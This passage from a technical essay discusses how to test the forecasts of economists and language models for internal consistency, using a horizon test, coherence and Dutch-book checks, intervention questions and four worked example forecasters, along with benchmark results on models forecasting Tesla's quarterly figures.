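covariance of c and b ÷ covariance of a and b

The errors in a and b are unrelated, so they drop out of both covariances. That leaves 0.8/1 = 0.8, the right answer. The quarter-two forecasts also need a second wording, because they are the starting point for predicting quarter three. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts About Beliefs and Portfolios*, took the same precaution with investors, asking about expected share returns both as a single number and as probabilities for different outcomes.

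An instrument works only if the two answers don't share their errors. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), a study of how people's effort responds to pay, argues that this assumption is easier to defend when the questions differ and use different units. For a language model, the second wording could ask for the price index instead of the inflation rate, or for the number of unemployed people per 1,000 in the labour force. If both wordings still lead the model to the same familiar round number, some bias remains. A shared error with a variance of 0.1 would make the estimate in the example 0.8/1.1, or 0.73.

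How much this matters depends on the model. When the Forma researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same company's accounts five times, its one-quarter forecasts varied with a standard deviation of only 0.03, on a scale where companies differ by 1. Noise that small would hardly affect Â. But rewording a question may change the answer more than repeating it, so the tester should measure both effects.

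### When a coherent forecaster fails

The horizon restriction assumes that two variables follow one stable linear law. A forecaster with a good model can violate any part of that assumption, so the joint-hypothesis problem arises again.

The simplest case is a rule that uses data from more than one quarter. Suppose a forecaster predicts next quarter's inflation gap as 0.5 times this quarter's gap plus 0.3 times last quarter's. Two countries have a gap of 2 points now, but last quarter the gap was 2 points in the first country and 0 in the second.

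| | Quarter one | Quarter two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap was 2 last quarter | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| Gap was 0 last quarter | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

No single coefficient turns quarter-one forecasts into quarter-two forecasts, so the forecaster fails a test that assumes one. *A Spectral Generalisation of the Variance Ratio* (2026) uses the same reasoning on US share returns. If only the latest value matters, estimates of persistence from different horizons should agree. For the movement common to 49 industries, the estimates disagreed even in sign, and a model with two lags fitted better. If the tester adds the previous quarter's figures to the proposed test's list of variables, this forecaster will pass.

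News about the future causes similar trouble. If a government has announced a tax rise that takes effect in two quarters, a sensible forecaster includes its effect in the inflation forecast for quarter two but not for quarter one. Goldstein and Gorodnichenko, in *Expectations Formation and Forward Information*, find signs of such information in professional surveys, where it limits how well short-range forecasts explain longer-range ones. Histories of invented countries contain no announcements, so the problem arises mainly with real histories.

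A non-linear rule is harder to deal with because no single Â fits every country. For example, a forecaster may think that the central bank tolerates small overshoots of inflation but reacts sharply to large ones. The tester can then estimate one matrix for countries with small gaps and another for countries with large ones, and check whether each predicts quarter three within its own group. A forecaster who expects policy to change halfway through the forecast is in effect switching from one Â to another. For an invented country, the tester can rule this out by stating in the prompt that the central bank will keep its present rule.

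Each of these allowances makes the test more forgiving, and with enough of them nothing can fail it. Suppose the tester lets the forecaster have hidden variables, whose values may differ from country to country but which obey the same linear law everywhere. For 50 countries and three quarters, the restrictions that remain are:

| Hidden variables | What the forecasts must still satisfy | Equations | Coefficients |
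|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each quarter's forecasts follow from the previous quarter's | 200 | 4 |
| Two | Quarter three's forecasts follow from those for quarters one and two together | 100 | 8 |
| Four | Nothing | 0 | – |

With four hidden variables, the forecaster's state has six numbers, as many as there are forecasts for each country. The hidden variables can then be the forecasts for quarters two and three, and a law that moves them forward one place each quarter will fit any answers, including random ones. Asking about quarters four and five as well would raise the number of hidden variables needed to do this from four to eight.

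The tester should therefore decide how many extra variables to allow before looking at the answers, and consider what each one could be. Invented economies help because the prompt can state that nothing except inflation and unemployment affects either of them. If a model passes step 2 for invented economies but fails for real countries, it may well be using information about the real ones that the tester left out. If it fails for both, hidden variables are a much less convincing explanation for the failures.

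## Four forecasters put through both kinds of test

Suppose four forecasters each predict inflation and the quarterly change in the unemployment rate for the same two countries, one, two and three quarters ahead. Their answers contain no random error, so any failure comes from how they forecast. All figures are written as (inflation, unemployment change) in percentage points from normal, so a forecast of (2, 0) means that inflation will be 2 points above normal and unemployment will change at its normal pace.

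### Forecaster 1 uses one law throughout

Forecaster 1 believes that:

next quarter's inflation = 0.8 × this quarter's inflation

next quarter's unemployment change = 0.15 × this quarter's inflation + 0.6 × this quarter's unemployment change

The rows of Â are therefore (0.8, 0) and (0.15, 0.6). Each extra point of inflation adds 0.15 points to the next quarter's unemployment change, while unemployment has no effect on inflation. The forecasts are:

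| | Quarter one | Quarter two | Quarter three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.30) | (1.28, 0.42) |
| Second country | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.36) |

A tester with only this table can work out the law. In the first country, only inflation differs from normal in quarter one, so dividing the quarter-two forecasts by 2 gives the effects of one point of inflation, 0.8 and 0.15. In the second country, only unemployment differs from normal, and its effects are 0 and 0.6. These four numbers make up Â.

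The horizon test then uses Â to predict quarter three. For the first country, inflation should be 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and the unemployment change should be 0.15 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.42. For the second, they should be 0 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The forecaster's figures match all four predictions.

The tester also asks what would happen next quarter if something raised inflation by one point now and left everything else unchanged. Forecaster 1 answers that inflation would be 0.8 points higher and the unemployment change 0.15 points higher, which matches the first column of Â. It takes every stated probability from a single distribution, so no Dutch book can be made against it.

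### Forecaster 2 breaks the law once

Forecaster 2 gives the same answers, except that it forecasts −0.20 instead of 0.42 for the first country's unemployment change in quarter three. Its forecasts for quarters one and two still imply the same Â, so its quarter-three forecast is 0.62 below the implied value and it fails the horizon test.

Real answers would vary from run to run. If each answer had a random error of 0.1 points, a miss this large would still be more than three standard deviations, even with Â estimated from only two countries.

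However, no logical check can detect this failure, because any set of averages can come from some probability distribution. Let the stated averages be m₁, m₂ and so on, one for each quantity. A distribution that gives probability 1 to a single future, in which the first quantity equals m₁, the second equals m₂, and so on, has exactly these averages, so the forecasts are coherent.

The same proof works in terms of bets. Suppose a contract on each quantity pays $1 for every point of the outcome and costs the stated average. If a bettor buys bᵢ contracts on quantity i, and the outcome is Xᵢ, the profit is

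Σ bᵢ(Xᵢ − mᵢ)

If every outcome turns out to equal its stated average, this profit is zero whatever the stakes, so no combination of these bets can guarantee a profit.

This also works for a forecaster who is uncertain about the future. Forecaster 1's answers come from a distribution over possible futures. If we lower the first country's unemployment change in quarter three by 0.62 in every one of those futures, the uncertainty and the correlations stay the same, but the averages become Forecaster 2's. Forecaster 2 could use this new distribution to answer any number of questions about probabilities, including conditional ones, without contradiction. The ten checks that Paleka and colleagues ran apply only to yes-or-no questions. The researchers suggest that the approach could extend to whole probability distributions, but Forecaster 2 could pass the extended checks too.

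### When logic does restrict averages

The proof assumes that the quantities could all equal their stated averages at once. If some combinations of outcomes are impossible, a coherent set of averages must be a weighted mix of the possible combinations, a general result that appears in *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (2012). For a single quantity, this means only that the average must lie between the lowest and highest possible values, as *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) explains. This rules out an average unemployment rate of −1% but not an unlikely one such as 30%.

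Definitions restrict averages more tightly. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) proves that stated averages are coherent exactly when they obey every linear relation that the quantities always obey. One task in *Investor's Last Exam* asks for a bank's interest expense, the interest it pays in cash, and the interest it still owes at the end of the period. If it owes $10 million at the start, incurs $50 million and pays $45 million, it must owe $15 million at the end. If a forecaster gives those figures for expense and payment but $18 million for the final balance, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit.

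Logic can also link an average to a probability for the same variable. The unemployment rate can't be negative, so if it has an 80% chance of exceeding 4%, its average must be at least 0.8 × 4 = 3.2%. A forecaster who gives that probability and an average of 3% is incoherent. But no definition connects a country's inflation to its unemployment, so ruling out Forecaster 2's −0.20 requires a theory of the economy.

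### Forecaster 3 describes a link but doesn't use it

Forecaster 3 projects each variable from its own past. Its forecasts carry 80% of the inflation gap and 60% of the unemployment gap into the next quarter. The forecasts for the first country are (2, 0), (1.6, 0) and (1.28, 0), and those for the second country match Forecaster 1's.

These forecasts pass the horizon test perfectly, with a diagonal law whose rows are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6). They also pass every logical check, by the proof above. A tester who saw only these answers would conclude that Forecaster 3's model of the world has no link between inflation and unemployment.

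But when the tester asks what would happen if something raised inflation by one point, Forecaster 3 predicts that the next quarter's unemployment change would be 0.15 points higher, while the diagonal law implies no effect. If Forecaster 3 had applied the 0.15 consistently, it would have predicted an unemployment change of 0.30 for the first country in quarter two, not 0. The tester can find this mismatch only by asking the intervention question.

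A language model could easily answer in this way. It may have been trained on many explanations of how inflation leads to job losses and repeat them when asked about causes, but continue each series separately when asked for a forecast.

The mismatch is also much smaller than Forecaster 2's, so if the answers were noisy, the tester would have to average over many countries to detect it.

Forecaster 3 might still have a consistent causal model. In that model, each point of inflation could raise the unemployment change by 0.15, but high inflation would usually come with strong demand, which lowers the change by the same amount. The two effects cancel in ordinary forecasts, but only the first remains if something other than demand raises inflation. If told that statisticians had revised inflation up by one point, a forecaster with this model would leave its unemployment forecast alone, but one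 repeating a familiar explanation might still add 0.15.

### Forecaster 4 gives impossible probabilities

Forecaster 4 uses Â for every average and for the intervention question, but answers questions about probabilities by intuition. For one quarter, it gives inflation a 0.40 probability of being above 3% and a 0.46 probability of being above 4%. Inflation above 4% is also above 3%, so the second probability can't coherently be larger than the first.

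A bettor can buy half a contract on inflation above 3% for $0.20 and sell half a contract on inflation above 4% for $0.23. If inflation is 3% or less, neither contract pays. If it is above 4%, the bettor receives $0.50 and pays out $0.50. If it is in between, the bettor receives $0.50 and pays out nothing. The bettor therefore always makes at least $0.03. The total stake is one contract, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.03. The nearest coherent answers give both events a probability of 0.43.

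The structural tests miss this because Â determines only the averages, while probabilities also depend on the spread and shape of the forecaster's distribution. If normal inflation is 1.5%, Forecaster 4's average for the first country in quarter three is 2.78%. A bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 0.87 points puts 40% of outcomes above 3% but only 8% above 4%. Under that curve, 0.46 would be the mistaken answer, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

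Whether Forecaster 4 fails in practice also depends on the tester's tolerance. These two answers get an arbitrage score of 0.004 under the method of Paleka and colleagues, so they would pass that method's threshold of 0.01. The answers are 6 points apart, and at probabilities like these they would have to be about 10 points apart to fail.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five language models ever rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In English, three models never did, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time, and Mistral Large did so 10% of the time. The models' answers should also have kept moving in one direction as the "dose" of something increased, but 28% to 33% of the time they did not.

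*OptimismBench* treats both rules as axioms of probability, but only the first is one. Probability theory doesn't require a larger dose to have a larger effect, so the second rule is closer to a structural restriction. The results may suggest that models follow logical rules more easily than structural ones, but the second rule could also be easier to break by accident. If the right answers for two doses are nearly the same, a small random error can reverse their order.

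### Forecaster 1 in a different economy

Now suppose the true effect of inflation on the unemployment change is 0.03 instead of 0.15, and the rest of Â is right. These figures are close to the actual and perceived effects that Hou and Wang estimated for households. Forecaster 1's answers don't change, so they still pass the logical checks, the horizon test and the intervention question.

The unemployment forecasts are now badly wrong. If quarter one turns out as predicted, at (2, 0), the average outcomes for the first country are:

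| Unemployment change | Forecast | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter two | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Quarter three | 0.42 | 0.084 |

Both forecasts are five times too large. Together, they put the unemployment rate nearly 0.6 points too high by the end of quarter three. Consistency also carries the error forward, because Forecaster 1 bases its quarter-three forecast on its quarter-two forecast. The quarter-two error accounts for 0.144 points of the 0.336-point error in quarter three.

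Only outcomes can show that Forecaster 1 is wrong, and collecting enough of them may take a long time. Hou and Wang used forty years of data to estimate the actual effect at 0.034, with a standard error of 0.042. Even if a tester questioned a language model until the perceived effect of 0.15 was known almost exactly, the gap between 0.15 and 0.034 would be only 2.8 standard errors. With ten years of data, the standard error would roughly double, and the gap would be small enough to arise by chance.

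### Consistent forecasts that missed every target

*Investor's Last Exam*, published in October 2026, includes a real example of sound calculations with inaccurate forecasts. One of its 86 tasks was to forecast Tesla's vehicle deliveries, revenue and automotive gross margin for the second quarter of 2026, using information available by 22 June. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max all earned 50 out of 50 for their supporting analysis and 0 out of 50 for accuracy.

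Tesla delivered more than 480,000 vehicles, 25% more than a year earlier, and its revenue was $28.2 billion, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Sets Records in Q2 Deliveries and Revenue* (2026). Each of the three systems underestimated deliveries by at least 38,000 and revenue by at least $1.69 billion, and overestimated the margin by more than two percentage points. The systems linked the figures correctly and made recommendations that followed from their forecasts, but their assumptions were wrong.

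One mistaken assumption could have caused all three errors. If a system's forecasts rested on the assumption that Tesla would protect its prices and accept lower sales, they would be too low for deliveries, and therefore for revenue, but too high for margin. The systems may have gone wrong in some other way, but we should expect errors like these when one faulty assumption feeds several linked forecasts.

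Like Forecaster 1's forecasts, the Tesla forecasts are consistent and wrong, but they are weaker evidence about the systems' models of the world. Each system produced all its forecasts in a single answer, so it could make them agree with one another. One bad quarter also doesn't show that a forecaster's model is wrong. *Investor's Last Exam* warns that unpredictable events can make sound analysis miss. Forecaster 1, by contrast, would overestimate the effect of inflation every quarter.

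Across all the tasks, the systems whose linked figures agreed best weren't always the most accurate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first of eleven for accuracy but sixth for agreement. It scored 40.3 out of 100 for accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 37.7 and ranked first for agreement.

### The results side by side

The last two columns of the table show how far each forecaster's prediction of the first country's unemployment change in quarter three is from the average outcome, again assuming that quarter one turns out as predicted.

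| Forecaster | Logical checks | Horizon test | Intervention question | Miss if the true effect is 0.15 | Miss if the true effect is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: uses Â throughout | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2: breaks Â in quarter three | Passes | Fails | Passes | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 3: projects each variable separately | Passes | Passes | Fails | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 4: uses Â but gives impossible probabilities | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0 | 0.34 |

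If inflation's true effect is 0.03, Forecaster 3 makes the best prediction, because ignoring a small effect causes less error than exaggerating it fivefold. It does so even though it contradicts that prediction when asked about an intervention. Forecaster 2's stray answer is also closer to the truth than the answer from the consistent law.

Forecaster 2's failure depends on assuming that inflation and unemployment are the only relevant variables. Suppose the first country's government has announced a hiring programme that will lower the unemployment change by 0.62 points in quarter three. A forecaster who used Â and knew about the programme would predict 0.42 − 0.62 = −0.20. Once this hidden variable is included, all of Forecaster 2's answers fit one law.

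A different hidden variable could even reverse the apparent effect of inflation. Suppose Forecaster 2 believes that each point of inflation lowers the next quarter's unemployment change by 0.2375 points, but knows that firms in the first country have announced layoffs that will add 0.775 points in quarter two. The forecast for quarter two is 0.775 − 2 × 0.2375 = 0.30, and the forecast for quarter three is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.2375 × 1.6 = −0.20. These are exactly the answers Forecaster 2 gave.

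The intervention question can distinguish these two explanations. Forecaster 2 predicts that raising inflation by one point would add 0.15 to the unemployment change, which fits the hiring programme but not the layoffs. The tester can also ask for a quarter-four forecast. If the programme has no further direct effect, the forecast should be 0.15 × 1.28 + 0.6 × (−0.20), or about 0.07. Finally, the tester can repeat the quarter-three question, adding that the government has announced no new policies. If the programme was the reason for the forecast of −0.20, Forecaster 2 should now forecast 0.42.
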